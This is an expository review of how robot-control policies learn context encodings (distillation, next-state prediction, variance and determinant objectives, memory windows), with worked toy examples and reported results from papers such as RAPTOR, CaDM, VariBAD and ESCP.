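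Single-loop training predates SPARC. *Regularized Online Adaptation*, the training procedure in *Deep Whole-Body Control* (2022), initialises the privileged encoder, the history network and the policy together. The privileged encoder supplies the encoding in most rounds of data collection, and the history network supplies it at regular intervals, whereas SPARC uses its adapter to collect all the data.

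Grooten and colleagues tested how much that choice matters by letting the expert drive during training instead. On familiar cars, the expert's data gave slightly faster laps on two of three tracks, but the differences were no larger than the uncertainty from three training runs. On unseen cars, the adapter's data did somewhat better, mainly on the longest track. The argument for using data from the history-based policy is sound, but the benefit in this test was small, possibly because the expert's exploration during training already produced plenty of imperfect driving.

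SPARC finished laps with more of the unseen cars than the two-phase method did on two tracks, and tied with it on the third. Each training episode had a single context and started with an empty history, so φ never trained on a window that contained data from an earlier context.

### Copying the action instead of the encoding

Rapid Motor Adaptation and SPARC are forms of teacher–student distillation, in which a teacher with privileged information supplies the targets for a student without it. The student can also copy the teacher's actions directly. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) did this for quadrotor drones, generating 1,000 sets of physical parameters and training a separate teacher for each. Each teacher's drone never changes, so the teacher doesn't have to infer its parameters. The teacher also observes the true motor speeds and outside forces, which most real drones can't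 observe.

One recurrent network then learned to stand in for all 1,000 teachers. With π_c as the teacher for context c, its loss is

L(student) = E[ ‖student(h, s) − π_c(s)‖² ]

where s also includes the teacher's extra readings, which the student does not receive. The teachers flew the drones for the first 10 of 1,000 rounds of training. After that the student flew, and the matching teacher supplied the motor commands it would have given in the same situations. Eschmann and colleagues kept only the student's latest flights, partly to save memory, and found that this also made learning faster and the resulting policies better.

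An action target avoids the problem of redundant codes. If two contexts require the same command, their targets are the same, and the student does not need to distinguish them. The student still learned a good deal about the drones' physics. A linear function of its 16-number hidden state explained about 95% of the variation in thrust-to-weight ratio between drones, although the student was not trained to predict that ratio.

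The student has only 2,084 weights and flew ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg. On one small model, the Crazyflie, it followed a fast figure-eight with an average error of 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained for that drone alone. When the experimenters rested a tool on a drone in flight, the drone did not settle at a lower height. Physical parameters stayed constant within every training episode, but training included random outside forces, and a resting tool acts much like one. The result therefore may not show that the student can adapt to a kind of change that was absent from training.

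*RAPTOR* also bears on whether reward alone is enough. Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train a single recurrent policy by reinforcement learning and saw no sign that it would converge. Kumar and colleagues gave the history directly to a reward-trained policy and got unnatural gaits and poor performance. Neither team tried to build the best possible version of the approach it abandoned, and poorly tuned baselines have misled this field before. LocoFormer later succeeded with reward and a long memory, but it needed a very large amount of computation. Training all of *RAPTOR*'s teachers took about 34 hours on a laptop, and the distillation took another two. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the evidence suggests that adaptation can be learned without privileged information and takes less computation with it.

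### When the history does not determine the target

All these methods assume that the student can recover the teacher's privileged information. Take the robot on a line again, with k equally likely to be +1 or −1. A policy that is given k goes straight to the target with a = −k·s and never has to test the sign of k. At the start of a run, the student's history is empty, and the estimate of k with the lowest squared error is 0. The same rule then gives a = 0, which provides no information about k, so the estimate stays at 0.

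Data from the history-based policy do not help here, because 0 is the best estimate for a robot that has not moved. Copying actions fails in the same way, because two opposite pushes average to zero. A real network would rarely output exactly 0, and any stray movement would begin to reveal k. But the teacher never shows the student a deliberate test push, which a policy with memory can learn to make when trained on reward. Compressing c into z does not help either, because the policy needs the sign of k and any useful z must therefore contain it.

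*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) describes the general form of this problem, in which a student may be unable to match an expert whose actions differ greatly between states that the student cannot tell apart. It is less clear how often this matters in practice. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning that used no privileged information, on difficult simulated locomotion tasks. Which did better depended on how random the hidden dynamics were. This is plausible, since more randomness makes it harder to infer the hidden state from recent observations. They also found that adding noise to the teacher's motors during training could improve the student, so the best teacher is not always one trained for the student's exact environment.

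*RAIL* (2026) instead limits the teacher to a representation that the student can also compute from its own observations, so the teacher never learns behaviour that depends on information the student lacks. The paper reports a smaller gap between teacher and student in several environments. However, the teacher may perform less well because it cannot use some of its privileged information.

Another option is to repair the policy afterwards. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out that the first phase trains the policy with a perfect encoding, so the policy can do badly with an estimate. They added a third phase, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the policy while it acts on φ(h), and used the resulting policy to make a two-legged robot called Cassie walk. For the robot on a line, such a phase could teach the policy to make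 a test push when the encoding is 0. Adaptation would then no longer depend on supervised learning alone, and reward would ultimately determine how the policy responds to uncertainty.

### Changes the simulator leaves out

A supervised target can only represent what the simulator varies. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the situations in training should encompass those the robot will meet. This requirement need not be strictly met, since their robot walked on foam, sand and mud after training only on rigid ground. Softness was not among the 17 numbers in c, but presumably its effects on the legs resembled some mixture of friction, load and uneven terrain, which φ could encode. A change with effects unlike anything in training would have no suitable encoding.

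Some of the *RAPTOR* drones, for example, bobbed slowly up and down in flight. Eschmann and colleagues suspected that late velocity readings were the cause, and they reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying those readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The student relies heavily on changes in velocity to infer how a drone responds to its motors, and its training had never included such a delay. They concluded that errors in the values of the physical parameters hardly hampered the move to real drones, whereas differences in kind, such as delays in the control software, mattered much more. A designer can guard against a wrong value by widening the range used in training, but has to think of a missing variable and add it to the simulator before training can account for it.

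## The case for learning the encoding by predicting what happens next

A third group of researchers trains the context encoder by feeding its encoding to a model that predicts the next state. Robots record next states anyway, on real hardware as well as in simulation, so the designer doesn't need to know the values of the hidden variables or even list them. For example, a late velocity reading, like those suspected on the *RAPTOR* drones, changes what appears to follow from an action, so real flight records contain its effect even if the simulator leaves it out. The training data must still include varied contexts.

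The argument is short. Suppose a model predicts s' from the state s, the action a and an encoding z of recent history. Apart from random noise, s' depends only on s, a and the current context c. Once c is known, history adds nothing, so if z improves the prediction, z must contain information about c. In symbols,

I(z; s' | s, a) ≤ I(z; c | s, a)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, here with s and a already known.

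In the earlier example of the robot on a line, suppose s' = s + k·a + noise, with actions of size 1 and k equally likely to be 1 or 0.5. Without z, the best prediction uses k = 0.75 and is off by 0.25 in both contexts. The expected squared error is 0.1025, of which 0.04 is noise. If z encodes k, the error falls to 0.04. Minimising the error therefore trains the encoder to estimate k without labels for k. Parameter regression failed on the worn motor and the ice, but here the encoder doesn't need to distinguish them, because both give k = 0.2 and so the same next states.

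The inequality does not guarantee that z contains all of c, or that it contains nothing else.

### Forwards, backwards and several steps ahead

Lee, Seo and colleagues based their method, CaDM, on this argument in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its encoder takes the last H transitions (5 or 10 in their tests), each represented as an action and the state change that followed, and outputs an encoding z_t of 10 numbers.

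Two models receive z_t. The forward model assigns a probability P_fwd(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t, z_t) to each possible next state. The backward model does the reverse and assigns a probability P_back(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t, z_t) to each state the robot could have come from. Training adjusts the encoder and both models together to minimise

L = −(1/M) · Σ_{i=t}^{t+M−1} [ log P_fwd(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z_t) + β · log P_back(s_i | s_{i+1}, a_i, z_t) ]

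The loss is high when the models gave a low probability to what happened, and β sets the weight of the backward part. The sum covers the next M steps, again 5 or 10, and uses the same z_t for all of them, although each prediction starts from the true state at that step. Knowing the friction still helps to predict step t + 8, while a passing fact about step t helps little, so the loss encourages the encoder to keep information that lasts. The backward part is meant to keep the encoder from concentrating too much on the forward dynamics of the training contexts. Lee and colleagues compared three versions of the loss on a simulated running body, and the complete version did best.

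The encoding can serve a planner or a policy. For most tasks, the planner samples 200 candidate action sequences, predicts 30 steps ahead with the forward model and z_t, scores the predictions with a given reward function, and resamples around the best sequences. It repeats this process at every step. The policy, π(a | s_t, z_t), takes the encoding as an extra input and learns through PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

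The team varied one or two physical parameters in each of several simulated tasks. In CartPole a cart balances a pole, in Pendulum a rod has to swing upright, and in the other tasks a simulated body has to run. The simulator drew the parameter values at the start of each episode and kept them fixed. Apart from CartPole's, the values are multiples of a standard value or close to one.

| Task and parameters | Training | Moderate test | Extreme test |
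|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, push force | 5–15 | 3–3.5 and 16.5–17 | 2–2.5 and 17.5–18 |
| CartPole, pole length | 0.40–0.60 | 0.25–0.30 and 0.70–0.75 | 0.15–0.20 and 0.80–0.85 |
| Pendulum, mass and length | 0.75–1.25 | 0.50–0.70 and 1.30–1.50 | 0.20–0.40 and 1.60–1.80 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and damping | 0.75–1.25 | 0.40–0.50 and 1.50–1.60 | 0.20–0.30 and 1.70–1.80 |
| Ant, leg mass | 0.85–1.00 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 |
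| SlimHumanoid, mass and damping | 0.80–1.25 | 0.60–0.70 and 1.50–1.60 | 0.40–0.50 and 1.70–1.80 |

The extreme test range printed for Ant is closer to the training range than the moderate one is. Returns were lower in the test labelled extreme, so the two entries may have been swapped. Another task, CrippledHalfCheetah, disabled a random actuator.

The strongest baseline was PETS, an ensemble of five dynamics models that receive no history. The next table gives the average return from planning with PETS alone and with CaDM added.

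| Task | Training | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 194 → 196 | 171 → 187 | 143 → 149 |
| Pendulum | −577 → −537 | −986 → −706 | −1,221 → −1,098 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,347 → 8,264 | 2,020 → 7,087 | 1,422 → 4,662 |
| Ant | 1,183 → 2,848 | 1,075 → 2,121 | 857 → 1,201 |
| CrippledHalfCheetah | 1,847 → 3,295 | 1,917 → 2,619 | 1,228 → 1,294 |
| SlimHumanoid | 1,340 → 1,372 | 759 → 904 | 810 → 815 |

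The HalfCheetah result was striking for 2020. Some of the gain isn't specific to new contexts, since the return on training contexts nearly doubled too. A model that can't distinguish a light body from a heavy one predicts poorly for both. But CaDM also kept 86% of its training return in the moderate test, while PETS kept 46%. On Ant, CaDM kept less of its training return than PETS did (74% versus 91%), although CaDM's return was still about twice as high. On SlimHumanoid, the gains were small compared with the spread between the five training runs.

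Feeding recent transitions straight into a single dynamics model, without an encoder, did worse than using no history on five of the six tasks and slightly better on CartPole. On the moderate HalfCheetah test, the model without history scored 1,027, the model with raw history 761, and the model with CaDM 1,556. Lee and colleagues concluded that inferring the context and predicting the next state work better when done separately. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the model with raw history was trained only on one-step forward prediction, without the backward and multi-step parts of CaDM's loss.

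When a policy replaced the planner, PPO alone achieved a return of 808 on that test, compared with 642 with an encoder trained on reward and 1,224 with CaDM's encoder. These results favour prediction as a training signal, but the standard deviations across runs were large, between about 490 and 630.

### A belief instead of a single estimate

CaDM gives the policy one vector, with no indication of how reliable it is. On the line, an estimate of k = 0 could mean that the motor is dead, or that k is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Pushing is pointless in the first case, but in the second a single test push reveals the sign. A policy that receives only the estimate has to treat the two cases alike. If it also receives the standard deviation, which is 0 for the dead motor and 1 for the unknown sign, it can learn to make the test push only in the second case.

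*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) provides this second number. A recurrent encoder reads the history h_t since the task began and outputs a mean and a variance for each component of z. These define a bell-shaped distribution q(z | h_t), the agent's current belief about the context. A second network, the decoder, predicts each next state and reward from the state, the action and a z drawn from that distribution.

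The decoder has to predict the entire trajectory τ, including steps that were still in the future at time t. This is possible because training uses recorded episodes. Ideally, training would maximise log p(τ), the log probability of the recorded states and rewards, averaged over every possible z. That average is too expensive to compute, so variBAD maximises a quantity that can never exceed it:

log p(τ) ≥ E_{z~q(z|h_t)} [ log p(τ | z) ] − KL( q(z | h_t) ‖ p(z) )

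The first term measures how well the decoder predicts the trajectory from encodings drawn from the current belief. Maximising it alone would concentrate the belief on the single best z, however little evidence there was. The second term penalises moving the belief away from the prior p(z), which is a standard normal distribution at the start and the previous step's belief after that. Changing the belief after an uninformative transition incurs this penalty without improving the predictions, so the belief narrows only when a transition is informative enough for the better predictions to outweigh the penalty.

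Since the decoder also predicts rewards, z can represent a hidden goal. CaDM's loss covers only states, and its planner is given the reward function.

The policy receives the full belief, learned through prediction, as means and variances. It is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise return over the whole task, and so learns how to act when the belief is uncertain. Zintgraf and colleagues found that they usually didn't need to train the encoder to maximise return as well, so in their experiments they trained it on the bound alone. The decoder is not used after training.

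A 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal illustrates the benefit. The agent starts in one corner, gains 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. After each 15-step episode it returns to the start, but the goal stays where it was. The optimal strategy under uncertainty searches the possible cells systematically. Posterior sampling, a common shortcut, picks one possible goal at random, walks straight there and then picks another, often crossing cells it has already ruled out. Posterior sampling needed six episodes to match an agent that knew the goal from the start, while the optimal strategy needed two and variBAD needed three. As variBAD searched, its decoder's predicted chance of reward dropped to zero in the cells it had visited, and the variance of its belief fell close to zero when it found the goal.

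Zintgraf and colleagues also tested simulated running tasks in which the agent had to infer a direction, a target speed or its body's physical parameters. Only variBAD and RL² adapted within the first episode. RL² is variBAD without the decoder and the bound, so comparing the two is a fairly direct test of adding prediction to a memory trained on reward. RL² did worse on one of the four tasks, and it trained more slowly and less stably. Ni and colleagues later narrowed the gap with better-tuned recurrent agents, but did not close it on every task. The journal version of *VariBAD* adds results on Meta-World ML1, where variBAD was the first method to fully solve two of the three tasks.

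VariBAD assumes that one fixed z describes the entire task, which a change within an episode violates.

### Ignoring order, and dividing the dynamics into clusters

If the context is constant, the order of the transitions doesn't matter, because Bayes' rule multiplies the same factors in any order. Evans, Thankaraj and Pinto (2022), in *Context is Everything*, used this to simplify the encoder. Their simplest version processes each transition separately with the same network g and averages the results:

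z = (1/N) · Σ_{i=1}^{N} g(s_i, a_i, s'_i)

Averaging the readings (s' − s)/a on the line is the same design with g written by hand. A second version uses a transformer without position labels, which can give less weight to uninformative transitions. Both versions accept any number of transitions. On a real sliding task, the averaging encoder was trained with 4 examples per object, but its prediction error kept falling when it received 8 and then 16.

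The averaging encoder led to better predictions than the true parameters did on three simulated bodies with parameter values absent from training. For a swimming body, the mean squared error was 0.0017 with the averaging encoder, 0.0089 with the true parameters and 0.0455 with no context. Evans and colleagues suggest that many combinations of parameters produce similar behaviour, so an encoding of the behaviour carries over to new combinations more easily. The true parameters led to better predictions for pushing a box, where one number, the offset of the box's centre of mass, determined most of the outcome.

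Ignoring the order of readings is a problem when the context changes, because a window with eight readings near 1 and eight near 0.5 gives the same encoding whether the robot has just stepped onto the ice or just left it.

*Trajectory-wise Multiple Choice Learning for Dynamics Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* addresses a different weakness, that a single predictor may have to cover very different dynamics. Seo, Lee and colleagues disabled one leg of a simulated four-legged robot and found that the same action led to separate clusters of next positions, depending on which leg it was. A single prediction can land between the clusters, where no robot ever goes. In their method, several output layers, called heads, therefore share one network and one encoding, and the loss counts only the best head for each piece of trajectory:

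L = E [ min over heads j of −(1/M) · Σ_i log P_j(s_{i+1} | s_i, a_i, z_i) ]

Only the winning head improves on that piece, so each head specialises. On a cart-and-pole task with four masses, one head won 95% of the trajectories for the lightest mass, a second won all of those for the next lightest, and a third won nearly all the rest. On another task, the heads hardly specialised when the winner was picked for each transition instead of for a longer piece. The planner uses whichever head has made the smallest errors over recent transitions.

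Seo and colleagues trained the methods on HalfCheetah with four mass multipliers from 0.25 to 2.5, then tested them with values just outside that range. Their method's average return was 19,280, against 2,224 for PETS. CaDM did not consistently beat PETS in these tests, which they attribute to the small number of distinct training contexts. Their own method still needed an encoder like CaDM's, since removing it lowered the return steeply. It worked best on HalfCheetah with three heads, and with more, similar dynamics were split between heads.

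### Detail the policy does not need

An encoder trained on a prediction loss keeps the information that most reduces prediction error, which may have little to do with the task. Suppose the robot on a line also carries a thermometer whose readings depend on hidden weather. Knowing the weather lowers the squared error by 1, and knowing k lowers it by 0.0625. An encoder with room for only one number will encode the weather and drop k, although the policy needs k and not the weather. If the designer rescales the thermometer readings to a tenth of their size, knowing the weather lowers the error by only 0.01, and the encoder keeps k instead.

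In the sliding experiment by Evans and colleagues, a real robot arm had to push unfamiliar objects so that they slid to a target beyond its reach, after four example slides with each object. Better prediction generally went with better control. All three context encoders clearly beat the model without context, which had a prediction error of 7.9 cm and a success rate of 42.6%. Among the three, however, the transformer had the largest prediction error (6.2 cm, against 5.8 cm for averaging and 5.9 cm for a recurrent network) and the highest success rate (57.1%, against 53.7% and 53.9%). This is some evidence that the encoder that predicts best doesn't always give the best control. But with about 200 slides per encoder, each success rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the transformer's higher success rate could be chance.

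Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, studied what a world model, a model of the environment that an agent can use for planning or practice, learns from prediction alone. They trained two kinds of world model in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other rooms, where the rules of movement were the same. When the models received the agent's global position and direction, their errors rose in the new rooms, especially far from the training coordinates. The errors were much more stable when the input was distances to nearby obstacles, and intermediate when the models received both kinds of input. A representation learned by one of the models did not remove the dependence on location. The study is preliminary and did not test a context encoder, and distances are almost ideal inputs for a task in which rooms differ mainly in location. Even so, a model trained to predict evidently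 kept details of the training room that it did not need.

Designers can reduce this problem by choosing what the encoder reads and predicts. CaDM feeds its encoder state changes, which removes absolute position from the input, and variBAD predicts rewards, which gives some weight to what matters for the task. A smaller encoding leaves less room for irrelevant detail, but the loss determines which information is dropped first, as in the thermometer example. How to learn representations that ignore such detail without losing information needed for prediction is, according to Mesbah and Wu, an open question.

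### When the model can do without the encoding

The opposite failure is an encoding that contains no information about the context. If a model can predict almost as well from the state and action alone, training gives the encoder little to learn from. With actions of size 0.1 on the line, knowing k lowers the expected squared error by only 0.000625, compared with 0.04 from noise. In variBAD, the second term of the bound makes this worse because it does not penalize a belief that never changes.

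A well-adapted policy can also produce data that a forward model can fit without learning the context. A robot that knows k and picks a = −s/k arrives at 0 every time, apart from noise. A forward model trained on its records can predict 0 in every context and reach the lowest possible error without z. Backward prediction requires k, because the starting state was −k·a. At least in this example, this is a better reason for CaDM's backward loss than the one in its paper. Another remedy is to include exploratory actions in the training data, so that the outcome again depends on k.

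A recurrent world model's memory can also take the place of the encoding. DreamerV3, a widely used recurrent world model, trains its policy on imagined trajectories and stores the past in a recurrent state. That state can gradually capture the context, but it also has to store everything else about the episode. *Dreaming of Many Worlds* supplied such a model with the true context. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) presents DALI, a method that infers the context with a separate encoder.

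DALI's encoder reads a short window and trains with a small predictor f of its own, which receives only the current observation o_t, the action and the encoding:

L_FD = E [ ‖o_{t+1} − f(o_t, a_t, z_t)‖² ]

Since f has no memory, any help from the past must come through z_t. To stop the encoding from collapsing to a constant, the team adds an optional second loss that ties it to x_t, the part of the world model's state inferred from the current observation:

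L_cross = E [ ‖x_t − W·z_t‖² ] + E [ ‖z_t − V·x_t‖² ]

W and V are learned matrices. The first part rules out a constant z_t, because W times a constant cannot match a changing x_t. The second part alone would allow one, since it is zero when V = 0 and z_t = 0. However, x_t describes the current observation, most of which has nothing to do with friction or gravity, so a loss that rewards reconstructing x_t also rewards storing that irrelevant detail in z_t.

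Röder and colleagues prove that a short window of recent transitions can be enough to encode the context. To capture a share 1 − δ of the context's entropy (a measure of its uncertainty), an encoding needs a window whose length grows only in proportion to log(1/δ) and a number of training windows that grows in proportion to 1/δ². The proof assumes that the context stays fixed within an episode, that small changes in it have small effects, that distant observations are nearly independent, and that the policy explores enough to make contexts distinguishable. The entropy of a continuous context depends on the units of measurement and can be zero or negative, so the theorem is more useful for showing how the requirements grow than for calculating the exact share.

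DALI improved on versions without context by up to 96.4%, and on contexts outside the training range it often beat versions that received the true context. Changing a component of the encoding that represented gravity made objects in the imagined trajectories fall faster or slower, as they should. DALI's context, like CaDM's, never changed within an episode. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) describes this as part of a wider gap, noting that most existing world-model methods do not address continual adaptation, especially across episodes.

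## The case for training the encoding to be fast and stable

A prediction loss measures how well an encoding helps to predict the data. If the encoding takes a dozen steps to settle, or keeps shifting while the friction stays the same, the loss rises only as much as the predictions get worse. *Adapt to Environment Sudden Changes by Learning a Context Sensitive Policy* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier encoders extract the context late and unsteadily, and that policies relying on them therefore handle sudden changes badly.

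A late encoding makes the policy act for the old context, while an unsteady one makes it change its behaviour when the environment hasn't changed and forces it to learn many codes for a single context. Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other because a longer average is steadier but slower, as in the example of the robot on a line. Luo and colleagues' method, ESCP (environment sensitive contextual policy learning), addresses both faults with two training objectives for the encoder and a limit on its memory.

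### One point for each environment

One of the objectives is variance minimisation. Suppose training uses M simulated environments, each with its own context, and let z̄_i be the average of all the encodings that the encoder produces in environment i. The variance for that environment is

V_i = E[ ‖z − z̄_i‖² ]

The average covers the whole episode, including the start, when the encoder has read only two or three transitions. Lowering V_i pulls those early encodings towards the same point as the late ones.

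Penalising the variance of the encoding within an episode discourages both slowness and instability. If the encoding stays 1 unit from its final value for the first 12 steps of a 100-step episode and then jumps to it, the variance is about 0.106. If it jumps after 2 steps, the variance is about 0.020. An encoding that reaches its final value at once but then jitters around it with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09, so the penalty is about the same as for a 12-step delay.

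If the first few transitions fit two environments equally well, the point halfway between their encodings minimises the variance, just as minimising squared error gives an average. Unlike VariBAD's belief, that single point does not represent uncertainty about which environment the policy is in.

### Keeping the environments apart

Variance minimisation has a trivial solution. An encoder that outputs the same vector for every history has zero variance in every environment and tells the policy nothing. Luo and colleagues rule this out by also maximising the determinant of a relational matrix R, which records how similar the environments' encodings are to one another. With a common measure of similarity, the entry for environments i and j is

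R_ij = exp( −‖z̄_i − z̄_j‖² / 2 )

Each environment has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries are all 1. For two environments at distance d, the determinant is 1 − R_12² = 1 − exp(−d²).

| Distance d | Similarity R_12 | Determinant | Slope of the log determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 19.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.2 |
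| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.9999 | 0.0007 |

Moving the two encodings from 0 to 1 unit apart raises the determinant by 0.63. Moving them from 1 to 3 units apart adds another 0.37, and any further separation adds at most about 0.0001. Separating environments the encoder had confused therefore raises the determinant a lot, while pushing distinct ones further apart barely changes it.

The determinant itself has an awkward feature at the start. Its slope, 2d·exp(−d²), is zero at d = 0, so a completely collapsed encoder would get no push in either direction. Taking the logarithm fixes this, because the slope of the logarithm is roughly 2/d when d is small. A minimal loss that combines the two objectives is

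L = (1/M) · Σ_i V_i − λ · log det R

where λ sets the weight of separation.

With more than two environments, the determinant is a stricter measure of separation than the average distance between encodings. An encoder could make the average distance large by mapping half the environments to one point and half to a distant one. But if any two environments share an encoding, R has two identical rows and its determinant is zero, however far away the others are.

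The two terms also determine the distance d between the environments' mean encodings. Suppose two environments are equally common and a share ε of the windows from each fits both equally well. Those windows are encoded at the halfway point, and the average variance is ε·d²/(4·(1 − ε)). This variance keeps growing with d, while the gain from separation levels off. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at d = 2.4 if 1% of windows are ambiguous, at 1.9 if 10% are, and at 1.3 if half are. Contexts that take longer to tell apart therefore end up closer together, which is sensible because confusing them then changes the policy's input less.

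To compute V_i and R, the designer must know which environment produced each training sample, but not its friction or gravity. This is more information than prediction requires, but less than parameter regression does. The approach could in principle work outside a simulator, because a team could sort real recordings by floor or payload without measuring either.

*A Relational Intervention Approach for Unsupervised Dynamics Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses even weaker labels, which identify only the trajectory each encoding came from and are available in any recording. Alongside a next-state prediction loss, it trains a small network, the relational head, to pull together encodings from the same trajectory and push apart those from different trajectories. However, a loss that relied on these labels alone would push apart encodings from different trajectories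 even when they came from the same environment. If the context changed partway through a trajectory, it would also pull together encodings that should differ.

Labels of either kind don't indicate which environments are similar. Parameter regression places the encoding for a gravity of 10 near the one for 9 and far from the one for 30, because its targets are numbers. Under the determinant objective, any layout with enough space between the encodings scores almost equally well. Whether a new gravity between two training values gets an encoding between theirs depends on how smoothly the network responds to its input.

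### A memory that ends after H steps

The remaining part of ESCP limits its recurrent encoder's memory to the last H transitions, whereas the hidden state of an ordinary recurrent encoder can keep a trace of every transition since the episode began. The example command in the public code sets H to 16, with 40 training environments and an encoding of two numbers.

Luo, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Recurrent Off-Policy RL Requires a Context-Encoder-Specific Learning Rate*, a later paper with the same first author, make an assumption that helps to show what truncation achieves. They assume that when two copies of a recurrent network start with different hidden states and receive the same inputs, the difference between those states shrinks at each step to at most a fraction K of its previous size, with K below 1. If one copy's hidden state encodes dry ground and the other's encodes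 ice, at most K^n of that difference is left after n steps.

For K = 0.9, the bound is 19% after 16 steps and practically zero after 100. For K = 0.99, it is 85% after 16 steps and 37% after 100. These are upper limits, so a well-trained network may forget faster when the evidence changes. Truncation removes everything from before the change from the encoder's input after H steps, whatever the network has learned.

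If every training episode has a single context, variance minimisation prepares the encoder for short windows but not for windows that mix transitions from two contexts. Three steps into an episode, the encoder receives only three transitions, all from the current context. Three steps after a mid-episode change, a 16-step window contains three new transitions and 13 stale ones. Variance minimisation would prepare the encoder for these mixed windows too if the context changed during training and the designer grouped each window by the environment in effect at its end.

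Truncation also makes the encoder easier to train. Many designers train recurrent policies on short trajectory segments to save computation and avoid instability, then run them on whole episodes, so the network must handle histories longer than any it was trained on. ESCP uses the same history length in training and deployment.

The instability itself has a fairly simple cause, which Luo and colleagues analyse in the 2024 paper. A training update slightly changes the network's output for a given input and hidden state, by at most ε. It also changes the next hidden state, which feeds into the step after that, and the effects add up. After t steps, the output can differ by as much as

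ε + C · ε · (1 − K^t)/(1 − K)

where C measures how strongly the output depends on the hidden state. In a simulated walking task, they updated the policy once and compared its actions before and after. By step 20, the difference was about five times as large as at the first step, and it eventually levelled off at about ten times. A 16-step limit would stop this growth early.

### Results after sudden changes

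Luo and colleagues tested ESCP on a grid-world and five locomotion tasks whose parameters changed to values both inside and outside the training distribution. They compared it with leading methods from meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents across many tasks so that they adapt to new ones. They report that ESCP recovered its encoding better after a change and adapted faster (ten times faster in the grid-world), with returns that were as good or better.

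These tests measure recovery after a change, but the tenfold figure is hard to interpret. It comes from the simplest task, and it could mean 5 steps instead of 50 or 50 instead of 500. The abstract by Luo and colleagues gives no figure for the gain in locomotion, where a body may also have to regain its balance after the encoding is right.

The main result also compares complete methods, so some of the speed-up, and possibly most of it, could come from the H-step limit rather than the two training objectives. If a competing method's memory runs through the whole episode, it may retain outdated history for a long time, and truncation alone would fix that. The objectives more clearly help keep the encoding steady and infer the new context from the few new transitions available before the window has refilled.

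### When H steps are too few

The price of a fixed window is that evidence stops accumulating. Suppose the effects of two contexts on each transition differ by Δ, and each transition also contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the contexts are equally likely, the best possible guess from H transitions is wrong with probability

P(error) = Φ( −Δ·√H / (2σ) )

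where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For H = 16, the error rate is 2.3% if Δ equals σ, 16% if Δ is half of σ, and 31% if it is a quarter. Getting back to 2.3% would take 64 transitions in the second case and 256 in the third. The 16-step encoder keeps making these errors even if the context has been constant for an hour.

A short window causes a different problem when evidence arrives only now and then. For example, a weak motor in one leg may be detectable only while that leg carries weight. With a long memory, the encoder can keep its estimate between such moments. With a short window, it loses the estimate once the last informative transition drops out, and the encoding drifts back towards the halfway point until the leg touches down again. A short window meant to help the encoder adapt can therefore reintroduce the fluctuation that variance minimisation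 should remove. LocoFormer instead gives its policy a much longer memory.

In the 2024 paper, Luo and colleagues write that truncation may limit performance. They propose RESeL, which has a longer memory, and test ESCP against it. RESeL trains a recurrent encoder on complete episodes using only the policy's ordinary reinforcement learning losses. To keep training stable, it changes the encoder's weights slowly, with a learning rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the other layers.

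The RESeL experiments followed ESCP's training settings and varied the gravity in simulated locomotion tasks. Each gravity was the normal value multiplied by 1.5^a, with a drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, so it ranged from about 0.3 to 3.4 times normal. Training used 40 gravity values, and testing used 20 others. RESeL earned clearly higher returns than ESCP with a four-legged body (Ant), a humanoid and a two-legged walker, and about the same with a one-legged hopper.

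On the hopper, RESeL also beat the remaining baselines, including one encoder trained to regress gravity and another trained to predict the next state. ESCP matched RESeL there, so it presumably beat them too. This result from one task is modest evidence for ESCP's objectives over the two main alternatives.

ESCP's training objectives evidently worked, since its encodings were closely related to the true gravity even though training needs only environment labels. Its policy still earned a lower return than RESeL's on three bodies. Luo and colleagues suggest that RESeL's encoder may also extract other information that raises the return. RESeL's longer memory is another possible explanation, but RESeL differs from ESCP in several other ways, including a newer recurrent architecture and an ensemble of eight critics. It also beat a more ordinary recurrent agent by a wide margin, so recurrent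 memory alone does not explain its lead.

The determinant objective may also have hurt ESCP. Among 40 gravities drawn in this way, the closest two differ by only about 0.15% on average. A policy can treat such a pair as identical, and the two are hard to distinguish from a short history. Yet the log determinant changes fastest for these pairs, so training works partly to separate gravities that the policy does not need to distinguish.

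The comparison in the RESeL paper measures returns under new gravity settings, not how quickly the policy recovers after a change, so it doesn't contradict ESCP's main claim. Chen and colleagues try to avoid choosing between a short window and a long one by inferring when the current regime began and adjusting the history length to match.

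## The case for inferring when the current regime began

A fixed window of H transitions still includes data from the old regime just after a change, and a hundred steps later it leaves out useful data from the current one. An agent that knew when the current regime began could use all the transitions since then and no older ones. For the robot on a line, with actions of size 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, averaging only the current regime's readings of k would keep shrinking the standard error, to 0.02 after 100 steps, with no bias from older data. But nothing signals the start of a regime, so the agent has to infer when it began as well as the value of k.

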